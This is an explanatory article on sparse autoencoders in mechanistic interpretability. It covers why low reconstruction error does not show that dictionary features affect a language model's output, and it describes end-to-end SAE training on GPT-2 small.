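# Dictionary features that compress a network's activations without affecting its output

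## What a sparse autoencoder summarises

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to approximate the activations of a larger network. An activation is the vector of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). The SAE approximates this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with how strongly it is active on a given token. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, and researchers often treat features as candidates for the parts from which a network builds its output.

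A dictionary can reproduce activations well and still contain features that have little effect on the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe a case in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They found the direction along which the activations just before layer 10 vary most. An SAE trained to reproduce these activations captured this direction faithfully, and its dictionary held a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from it. They then replaced each activation's component along the direction with the component from an unrelated text, at every position after the first. This changed GPT-2's predictions by only 0.01 in KL divergence (a measure explained below), the smallest change for any of the 30 directions of greatest variation.

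That experiment disturbed one direction to which many features contribute, so it does not show that any particular one of the 593 features has no effect on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests features individually in an image classifier. Suppressing any one of eight selected features changed no predictions, although it could slightly weaken the evidence for the classifier's choice.

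### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

GPT-2 small takes in text as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Its output at each position is a probability distribution over the next token. The model has 12 layers and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in. The vector before layer 10 therefore holds the token's identity and whatever the earlier layers have added.

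Some of what a sparse autoencoder summarises may not affect the prediction of the next token. Language models compute some features that appear redundant for that prediction. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces these features to particular parts of the training signal. They may help predict text further along, since attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, lets later tokens draw on earlier ones.

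A neuron is one unit inside a layer, with a single number as its value. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, researchers at Anthropic inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 SAE features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features. Most features also had no close match among the neurons. For 82 per cent of them, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature.

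The usual explanation is superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes this hypothesis and the assumption behind it, which is that the things a network represents correspond to directions in activation space. These directions need not line up with neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more things than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, and a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of these.

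Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Suppose two features' directions have a cosine of 0.1. When the first feature is active at strength 5, a readout along the second direction registers 0.5, even though the second feature is absent. If most features are absent from most tokens, such interference is rare, and the network gains more from representing the extra features than it loses. Bal trained a toy network to pass 32 inputs through a bottleneck of 8 numbers, with each input at zero 95 per cent of the time and each mattering a little less to the training objective than the one before. The network dropped the 10 least important inputs and represented the other 22 well, so each of the 8 numbers is a mixture of inputs.

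### Encoding, decoding and the local loss

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. In the version that Braun and colleagues use, it has two steps. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,a + b_e)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $f$ is a vector of $m$ strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary. The matrix $W_e$ and the vector $b_e$ are learned. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or active at some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

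$$\hat a = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i + b_d$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_d$ is a learned constant vector, and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. Each $d_i$ has length 1, so that $f_i$ alone gives the feature's strength. For GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, and Braun and colleagues gave the dictionary 60 times as many entries, so $m$ is 46,080.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder, and leaves the language model as it is, to make this quantity small on average over many tokens:

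$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \phi\,\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term of the training loss is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\phi$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\phi$ gives a shorter list of active features but a worse reconstruction.

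The penalty removes faint components, as intended, but it also makes the remaining ones too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose part of the activation has length $s$ along $d_i$ and no other feature overlaps with it. The SAE then minimises $(s-f_i)^2+\phi f_i$, which is lowest at $f_i = s-\phi/2$, or at zero if $s$ is smaller than $\phi/2$. Bal measured shrinkage on the toy network by keeping an SAE's choice of active features and re-optimising only their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5 per cent on average and the squared error fell by 91 per cent.

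Newer designs avoid the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of features that exceed their thresholds. In their standard form, both are still trained by comparing $a$ with $\hat a$. An SAE trained to reconstruct its own layer's activations sparsely is called a local SAE. Its loss does not include the network's output, whereas end-to-end SAEs are trained by comparing outputs.

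The language model runs without the SAE. The SAE's features enter the model's computation only when an experimenter feeds the reconstruction, or an edited version of it, back into the layer.

### In what sense this is a compression

The vector $f$ is 60 times longer than the activation it encodes, which looks like the opposite of compression. But nearly all of its entries are zero. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already holds the decoder. The sender names the active features and gives their strengths, which takes at most about

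$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 m)$$

bits per token. $L_0$ is the average number of active features per token, $B$ is the number of bits for each strength, and $\log_2 m$ is the number of bits needed to say which feature is meant. For a publicly released SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE a little, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because its reconstruction loses 7 per cent of the variance.

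The receiver also needs the dictionary, but only once. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each take about 134 million bits. The total savings exceed this after roughly 34,000 tokens, and SAE training runs use hundreds of millions. The compression depends on both using few features per token and sharing one dictionary across all tokens. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the data would need just one active feature per token, but it would be as long as the data and would not capture what different tokens have in common.

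### Four measures

Two of the standard measures, L0 and the number of live features, describe the summary itself. A feature is live if it activates at least once on a large sample of text (Braun and colleagues used 500,000 tokens). One of their local SAEs, at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, has an L0 of 69.4 and about 26,000 live features out of 46,080.

The other two describe what happens to the network when the reconstruction takes the activation's place. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The cross-entropy loss increase is the amount by which this average goes up after the replacement. KL divergence compares the whole distribution before, $p$, with the whole distribution after, $q$:

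$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends somewhat on which distribution comes first.

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens and a text that continues with "mat". The table gives the original probabilities and those under two hypothetical reconstructions.

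| | Original | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat (the actual next token) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| sofa | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| floor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.693 |
| Cross-entropy loss increase | – | 0.223 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original | – | 0.025 | 0.041 |

Reconstruction B changes the model's output more than A does, but it leaves the loss unchanged because "mat" keeps its probability. The increase in cross-entropy loss therefore measures damage to the model's performance, while KL divergence measures any change in its output, which makes KL divergence the safer test of whether a feature affects the output. The 0.01 from the layer-10 experiment is less than half of what reconstruction A produces here.

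The layer-6 SAE's summary is good, but GPT-2 does notably worse when it has to run on it. Its cross-entropy loss rises by 0.145, from 3.139 to 3.284, which means the geometric average of the probability it gives to the correct next token drops from about 4.3 to 3.7 per cent.

### Two things to explain

Philosophers call the thing an explanation is meant to explain the explanandum. When we evaluate an SAE by squared error and L0, the explanandum is the network's activations, whereas cross-entropy loss increase and KL divergence concern its output. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for both, noting that one can interpret a feature as a result of the network's inputs, by looking at when it is active, or as a cause of its outputs, by intervening on it.

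One kind of score can improve while the other barely changes. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from Alibaba, with a target L0 (the number of active features) of either 80 or 160. The higher target made little difference to the share of the activations' variance that the SAEs captured, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the model ran on the reconstructions. A small part of the activations evidently had a considerable effect on the output, whereas in the layer-10 case the SAE accurately captured something that had very little effect.

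The Apollo Research essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe the statistical structure of a layer, from "features of the model", which the network's own computations use. For example, a model might compute a function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that it treats as unrelated, even though the pairs $(x, y)$ fall on one complicated curve in all the data. The curve will still show up in the activations. An SAE that found it would describe the activations correctly, but it would be describing a fact about the data that the model never uses.

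In another of the essay's examples, sparsity itself causes the problem. A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one feature for each combination needs one active feature per object, while a dictionary of colours and shapes needs two. Sparsity therefore favours the four combinations, although the later layers use colour and shape. The "blue square" feature merges two variables that the network uses separately. This fault is different from being inert, since removing the feature might well change the output.

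These constructed cases show that a good account of the activations can miss what the network does with them, but not how often that happens in real dictionaries. There is also a case for explaining the activations in their own right. A reader's reply to the essay points out that someone who knows all the weights of a classifier separating A from B still cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, which requires studying the data that pass through it.

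Researchers usually use SAEs to learn why a model produces its output, but a local SAE gives a compact description of an intermediate stage. This raises the question of whether a compact description of the activations also explains the output. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that an explanation must show how the world produces the phenomenon, so on his view compactness alone would not be enough. Others hold that explaining consists in deriving many phenomena from few assumptions.

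## Causal relevance, and why reconstruction error does not measure it

Whether a compact description of a network's activations explains its output depends partly on whether the features in that description affect the output. Researchers who call a feature important or meaningful may be referring to any of four properties, and a feature can have some of them without the others.

### Presence, use, importance and steering

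A feature has presence if its strength carries information about something in the input. For example, knowing the strength could help someone guess whether the subject of the sentence is plural. Presence concerns only how the activation depends on the text, so deleting every later layer of the network would not change it.

Use means that the output depends on the feature. An experimenter tests for it by changing the feature's strength, leaving the rest of the activation alone and running the later layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, set the strength to zero, which amounts to subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation. Any change downstream must then come from that feature's contribution. For an input $x$, the size of the effect is

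$$\Delta_i(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid do(f_i=0))\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's original output distribution, and the second distribution is its output after the intervention. A feature is causally relevant if some intervention on its strength changes the output. An inert feature helps reconstruct activations, but $\Delta_i(x)$ stays close to zero on the inputs the experimenter tried.

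A feature's importance also depends on how often and how strongly it affects the output. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it is "important for explaining the network's behavior on the training distribution". For a single feature, the obvious measure of importance is the average of $\Delta_i(x)$ over training text.

Steering is a feature's capacity to change the output when an experimenter amplifies it, usually by adding a large multiple of $d_i$ to the activation. The feature need not have been active beforehand, and the multiple may far exceed any strength the feature reaches on ordinary text.

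An important feature must also be one the network uses. No other property on the list guarantees another.

### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers distinguished the presence of information from its use long before anyone trained an SAE. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but that does not make them a representation of it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example and argues more generally that a state can have high mutual information with something in the environment (knowing one greatly reduces uncertainty about the other) without functioning as a representation of it.

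Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the distinction into tests for language models. She proposes three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property $Z$ of its inputs. The activations must carry information about $Z$ (Information), the network must use that information to perform its task (Use), and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to be wrong about $Z$ on a particular input (Misrepresentation). Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, interpret the first two causally. Features of the input cause representations, and representations cause the model's behaviour.

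The test for Information is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts $Z$ from the activation. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the activation contains information about $Z$. The test for Use is harder because the experimenter must edit the activation so that every plausible probe for $Z$ becomes less certain, while probes for other properties keep roughly the same predictions. If the network uses $Z$, its output should then get worse "in an expected way".

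Harding borrows an example from a referee to explain that last clause. A model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If it was using information about grammatical number, removing that information should move both towards 50 per cent. Suppose that after the edit the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent. The output has changed a great deal, but this is no evidence that the edit removed information about number. A large $\Delta_i(x)$ therefore shows that a feature is causally relevant, but not that the researcher has labelled it correctly.

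To illustrate Misrepresentation, Harding considers a case in which BERT, an older Google language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may do this because an activation wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing that activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

A local SAE tests only for Information. Its encoder works much like a probe trained without labels. If a researcher finds that a feature's strength tracks plural subjects on fresh text, the activations carry information about grammatical number. But the local loss is computed without the later layers, so a low loss is not evidence of Use, or of Misrepresentation, which depends on how later layers respond to a wrong value.

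*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a network small enough to inspect completely. Part of the network's task is to determine whether two faces have the same expression. One internal variable correlates perfectly with the right answer to this question, and the network needs the variable to be correct to produce the correct output, so both Information and Use hold. When the corresponding part of a network takes the value for "same" on two faces with different expressions, the mistake helps explain why the final label is wrong.

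*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general and so less explanatory. This objection has less force for SAEs, where the question is usually why a model gives its output on some stated body of text. The paper also drops the third criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That change does not affect the difference between Information and Use.

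Removing an SAE feature only approximates the intervention Harding describes, because dictionary directions overlap and removing one feature also shifts the readouts along others. The test can also miss a feature the network uses if later layers can get the same information from a different direction.

### A dictionary with room for one direction

The direction that best reconstructs an activation can have no effect on the network's output, as an example with two components shows. Let the components $a_1$ and $a_2$ be independent, with mean zero and variances 9 and 1, and let the output be $y=a_2$. The dictionary can hold only one direction.

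Training on squared error favours the first component, because dropping $a_1$ causes an average error of 9 and dropping $a_2$ causes an average error of 1, whereas training on the output favours the second component.

| Direction in the dictionary | Activation variance captured | Output variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 90% | 0% |
| Second component | 10% | 100% |

The first dictionary has low reconstruction error, but when the network runs on the dictionary's reconstructions, $a_2$ is always zero and the output never changes.

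Projecting the activation onto the direction halfway between the two components captures 50 per cent of its variance, but produces a larger output error than ignoring $a_2$ altogether. The reconstruction of $a_2$ becomes $(a_1+a_2)/2$, which includes half of the large, irrelevant component $a_1$. As a result, the average squared error in the output is 2.5, compared with 1 for the dictionary that ignores $a_2$.

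Suppose the output were $100a_2$ instead. Losing $a_2$ would then do far more damage, but training on squared error would still favor the first component, because the weight of 100 is in a later layer that the local loss does not include. A dictionary with room for only one direction would therefore leave out the component the output needs. If it had room for two, it would capture both components and reproduce the output perfectly, but one of its features would have no effect on the output.

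Braun and colleagues consider why a large dictionary would not solve the problem. In practice, larger and sparser dictionaries tend to split a feature into several more specific ones, and in the limit there could be an entry for every data point. There are therefore always more distinctions than entries, and training on the local loss assigns entries to the distinctions that reduce squared error most. If activations were instead built from a small, finite set of true features, an SAE would find them all, including the important ones.

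### How much an error changes the output

The same comparison is possible for a real network if the errors are small. Suppose the reconstruction of an activation $a$ is $\hat a=a+d$, where the vector $d$ is the error. The network's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, then change by about $\delta=Jd$. The Jacobian matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each logit changes with each component of the activation. For one position in GPT-2 small, $J$ has 50,257 rows and 768 columns.

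If $p$ is the original distribution, the new one is $q(t)=p(t)e^{\delta_t}/\sum_s p(s)e^{\delta_s}$. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\ln\sum_t p(t)e^{\delta_t}-\sum_t p(t)\,\delta_t$$

When $\delta$ is small, the first-order terms cancel, and the leading term is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

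$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J\,d$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the earlier example with "mat", "sofa" and "floor", this formula gives 0.0245 for reconstruction A and 0.0403 for reconstruction B. The exact values are 0.0253 and 0.0405.

Squared error, $d^{\top}d$, weights every direction equally, whereas the KL formula weights directions through the matrix $M=J^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top})J$. An error that raises all the logits equally has no effect on the output, whatever its size. The weights also depend on the model's confidence. With two candidate tokens, an error in the difference between their logits is weighted by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either one. This weight is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when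 one has a probability of 99 per cent, so the same error adds about 25 times as much KL divergence in the first case.

The two measures rank all possible errors the same way only if $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the output is equally sensitive to every direction. Since $M$ differs from token to token, the multiple would also have to be the same for every token. There is no reason to expect this of a trained network. In the layer-10 experiment, the output was least sensitive to disturbances along the direction of greatest variance.

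Squared error still limits how much a reconstruction can damage the network's output, because under the approximation the KL divergence is at most half the squared error times the largest eigenvalue of $M$ (the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction). A reconstruction with almost no squared error therefore does almost no damage. Squared error would also be a fair guide if networks tended to give the most variance to whatever they rely on most. But every sparse SAE has to make some errors, and squared error is a poor basis for choosing which.

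Published comparisons show that reconstruction error and KL divergence can rank SAEs differently. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.13 and a KL divergence of 109, on the paper's scale, for a TopK SAE, and 0.17 and 83 for RouteSAE, another design. The TopK SAE therefore reconstructs the activations better but preserves the output less well.

The paper's new design does worse than the other two on both measures, with 0.24 and 495. *ScopeSAE* argues that this is not a fault, because the design removes a "prediction-orthogonal component" of the activation and shifts probability towards the correct next token, which moves the output away from the original model's. This may well improve prediction, but it is a poor result for anyone who wants to explain the original output. The result also suggests that the reconstruction changes more than inert content, since removing something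 with no effect on the output would raise the squared error but leave the KL divergence unchanged.

SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, keeps the measures apart. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) sets out, it reports mean squared error and explained variance for the activations, and two further scores for the output. One of these is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{with SAE})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{with zeros})}$$

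where the denominator is the damage from replacing the whole activation with zeros. Scores near 1 need some care, because zeroing an activation can be ruinous. If it produces a KL divergence of 10, a reconstruction that produces 0.1 scores 0.99, even though 0.1 is four times what reconstruction A produced in the earlier example.

Low squared error does not determine which directions the dictionary contains, either. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the directions from different runs were barely more similar than expected by chance.

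The KL formula holds for small errors, but removing a whole feature may not be a small change. The output can be flat around the current activation and then change sharply further away, in which case $M$ is zero even though the true effect is large. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran into a related problem. Their first-order estimate of each feature's effect on a chosen score was accurate for most features but too low in the early parts of the network. They got better estimates there by averaging the rates of change at ten points between the original value and the altered one.

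The formula as written also covers only the prediction at one position. Through attention, an error at position $t$ can affect the predictions at every position from $t$ onwards, so the full cost is a sum:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{s\ge t} d^{\top}J_s^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_s)-p_sp_s^{\top}\big)J_s\,d$$

Here $J_s$ and $p_s$ are the Jacobian and the output distribution for position $s$. A feature that appears to have no effect on the next-token prediction can have its whole effect in the later terms, for example if it helps predict text further along. Errors at several positions can reinforce or cancel one another, which adds cross terms to the sum.

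### Redundancy, rare inputs and extreme strengths

Any definition that relies on removing features one at a time can miss features that are redundant with each other. Suppose the output is $\min(1,\,f_1+f_2)$ and both features have strength 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both look inert, but removing both takes the output to 0. The KL formula also wrongly treats both as inert, because the output is constant around $f_1+f_2=2$ and $M$ is therefore zero in both directions.

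The definition can cover this case if it lets the experimenter change other features too. With $f_2$ set to 0, removing $f_1$ takes the output from 1 to 0, so $f_1$ is causally relevant. The definition must restrict these settings, or nearly every feature would count as relevant under some contrived arrangement of the others. A sensible restriction is to allow only values that the other features take on ordinary text. To divide the credit between $f_1$ and $f_2$, one can average over the two orders of removal. The feature removed second accounts for the entire drop, so each gets one half.

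How often this misleads researchers depends on how features occur together. Removing $f_1$ reveals its effect on inputs where $f_2$ is inactive. If the two always appear together with equal strength, removing one at a time never reveals their effects, but an L1 penalty on the SAE then favors merging them, because two perpendicular features of strength 1 incur a penalty of $2\phi$, while a single feature along their sum incurs about $1.41\phi$.

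Removing features one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. If the output is $\min(f_1,f_2)$ and both features are at 1, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, twice the original output. The effects of individual features therefore can't be treated as shares of the output and added together.

Averaging a feature's effect on the output over all tokens can hide the importance of a rare feature. Suppose one feature is active on one token in a million, and removing it on that token produces a KL divergence of 5, an enormous change. Its average effect is 0.000005. A second feature is active on one token in a hundred and changes the output by a negligible 0.001 each time. Its average effect is 0.00001, twice as large, although someone worried about unusual behaviour would much rather know about the first feature. Training the dictionary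 to preserve the network's output would not necessarily help, because that loss is also an average.

A negative result is also weaker evidence when a feature is rare. A feature that is active on one token in 500,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a random sample of 500,000 tokens, the number Braun and colleagues used to decide which features were live. The choice of inputs matters too. Harding points out that even if a network represents a property, removing it should do nothing on the many inputs where the property is irrelevant to the task. Testing for Use therefore requires working out beforehand which inputs should produce worse output. A feature that has no effect on general web text may be causally relevant on tax law or chess notation.

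Steering goes wrong in the opposite way, by producing real effects that the network would almost never show on ordinary text. Suppose the output in the two-component example were instead $y=a_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-20)$. The standard deviation of $a_1$ is 3, so if its values follow a bell curve, it exceeds 20 less than once in ten billion draws, and in practice the output still depends only on $a_2$. But an experimenter who adds 30 to $a_1$ will raise the output by about 10, and may conclude that the network uses the first component.

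A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network, so a steering result means little without a comparison. Removing a feature also requires a comparison. Liu and Deng pair each feature they remove with another from the same layer that is matched in size and active at the same position. If removing the first has a much larger effect than removing the second, the size of the change alone cannot explain the difference.

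Setting a feature to zero can itself produce an abnormal activation. If a feature's strength is always close to 10, zero is as unusual an input to the later layers as 20 would be, and the damage may show only that the network depends on that constant. As gentler alternatives, Marks and colleagues set features to their average value, and Braun and colleagues used values from unrelated text in the layer-10 experiment. Both methods test whether the feature's variation between inputs matters. The layer-10 result therefore shows that the exact value along that direction makes little difference after the first position, but it doesn't show what would happen if the component were removed.

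### When the output depends on what the SAE leaves out

A good reconstruction can mislead either because some features are inert or because the small part that the SAE fails to reconstruct matters a great deal. Two results from 2024, both on small models, first drew attention to the second problem.

Gurnee asked whether an SAE's errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, he compared replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions to replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original. The SAE's errors changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, as measured by KL divergence. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, and the gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token. For SAEs on the output of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites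 the finding as evidence that SAE errors are "pathological".

In the KL formula, the expected value of $d^{\top}Md$ for a random error of a given length is the squared length times the average sensitivity over all 768 directions. If squared error measured the damage correctly, the ratio would be 1. For small errors, a ratio of 3 means that the SAE's errors lie in directions to which the output is three times as sensitive as average.

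Random directions are a weak comparison, however, because a trained network may well be insensitive to most directions that its activations seldom take, and SAE errors do not point in random directions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly. Gurnee's test shows that two reconstructions with the same squared error can do very different amounts of damage, but not that SAEs tend to omit the most important content.

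Marks and colleagues looked at the role of the errors in a specific task. They worked with Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and wrote each activation as its reconstruction plus an error term:

$$a=\hat a+\varepsilon$$

They then treated the error terms as parts of the network alongside the features, and measured how much each part contributed to choosing the right verb form. In one of their examples, the score is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The experimenter runs the model on "The teacher", but gives one feature or error term the value it has on "The teachers", and records how much the score changes.

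The error terms accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of the activations. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms in the residual stream, the model's performance on the task collapsed. Removing the errors on attention outputs and on the outputs of the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) did less harm. The features were causally relevant too, since removing just a few of them left the model unable to do the task, even with all the error terms in place.

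A feature contributes along a single direction, whereas an error term is an entire vector that may contain many different things, so it is less surprising that removing an error term has a larger effect. Errors also cause so much damage in these experiments because researchers insert many SAEs into a model at once, and, as *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* explains, the errors then accumulate and all but destroy the model's performance. Adding the error terms back solves this, but it also lets in information that no feature encodes. A poor SAE leaves more of the activation in its error term, so an analysis that keeps the error terms can make a poor SAE look better than a good one.

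A 2025 follow-up, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, repeated the verb task on a larger model, Google's Gemma-2 2B. Removing the error terms from the residual stream again destroyed performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers repaired it completely. One hypothesis in the post is that an error term at one layer contains an unfinished version of something that appears as a proper feature a few layers later, so the early dictionaries would be missing content that the later ones have. The results are preliminary, and the planned test of the hypothesis was not completed.

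The same post found a weakness in the usual way of scoring such experiments. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the selected features and error terms keep their normal values:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the score with only the selected parts working normally, $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every part set to its average. When the model's confidence in its answer is low, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take extreme values. For one selection of about 1,000 parts, average faithfulness was 0.833 on all prompts and 0.526 on high-confidence prompts. The selection worked well on about half of the high-confidence prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

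According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), error terms are often among the most important contributors in analyses of this kind, and researchers cannot tell what they contain. The paper proposes a short final training stage that uses KL divergence. This should move some of the information the output depends on from the error term into the features, although the paper includes no tests of its SAEs on tasks like the one Marks and colleagues used.

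## Training a dictionary on the network's output

If reconstruction error is a poor guide to what the output depends on, an obvious remedy is to train the SAE on the output itself. Braun and colleagues did this in 2024 and compared the resulting dictionaries with local ones. Their early experiment used two small models, GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, which has 1 million parameters and was trained on short, simple stories. Training on the output has since become one of the usual options for SAEs, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists it alongside the TopK and JumpReLU designs.

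### The end-to-end loss

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a local one. During training, however, its reconstruction $\hat a$ replaces the activation, and the later layers run on it to produce an output distribution $\hat y$. If $y$ is the original output, the loss is

$$L_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y)+\phi\,\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The L1 penalty is the same as in the local loss. No term compares $\hat a$ with $a$, so the SAE can produce any vector for which the later layers give the same output.

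Training adjusts only the encoder and the decoder, and the language model stays frozen. The gradient is still computed backwards through the model's later layers to find how each number in $\hat a$ affects the KL divergence. If the model could change too, it might adapt to the dictionary, and the features would describe the adapted model. Braun and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues, who had to train the model alongside a similar kind of dictionary to get adequate performance.

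The KL divergence here has the altered distribution first, reversing the order used in the previous sections. For small errors, both orders have the same leading term, so end-to-end training replaces the squared error $d^{\top}d$ with roughly $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Md$, where $M$ is the matrix of output sensitivities.

This changes what happens to a direction that the output ignores. Suppose again that part of the activation has length $s$ along $d_i$ and that no other feature overlaps with it. Let $c=d_i^{\top}Md_i$ be the output's sensitivity along that direction. The SAE then minimises

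$$\tfrac12\,c\,(s-f_i)^2+\phi f_i$$

which is lowest at $f_i=s-\phi/c$, or at zero if $s$ is smaller than $\phi/c$. Under the local loss the cut-off was $\phi/2$, whatever the later layers did with the direction. Under the end-to-end loss, the cut-off grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. A feature along an inert direction incurs the L1 penalty and gets nothing in return, so training should switch it off.

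### Keeping the later activations close

An end-to-end SAE might match the output by sending the later layers through computations that the network does not normally perform. To make this less likely, Braun and colleagues also trained end-to-end-plus-downstream SAEs, whose loss has one more term:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y)+\phi\,\lVert f\rVert_1+\frac{\beta_l}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

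$l$ is the layer with the SAE and $N$ is the number of layers. The vectors $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at a later layer $k$ without and with the SAE. The constant $\beta_l$ is the total weight on the errors at these later layers, and the formula divides this weight evenly among them. Braun and colleagues set $\beta_l$ to 2.5 for SAEs at layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 at layer 10. In practice, they also halved the KL term.

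The sum leaves out the SAE's own layer to let the SAE "clear out" content there that has no function. But GPT-2's layers add their updates to the residual stream, so anything the SAE drops at layer 6 is also missing from layer 7 onward, unless a later layer would have erased it anyway. The extra term therefore brings back some of the pressure to reconstruct everything. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may encourage features that matter less to the output.

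### The comparison

Braun and colleagues ran their main experiments on the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 6, which is halfway through the model because layer numbers start at zero. They repeated the experiments at layers 2 and 10. Every dictionary started with 46,080 features and was trained on about 410 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens each. Evaluation used another 500 samples.

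The results depend on the weight of the L1 penalty, so Braun and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary with a range of penalty weights and compared the resulting curves. Their public log, *GPT2 Learning functionally important features with end-to-end dictionary learning*, lists 21 runs for the layer 2 curves and 23 for the layer 6 curves.

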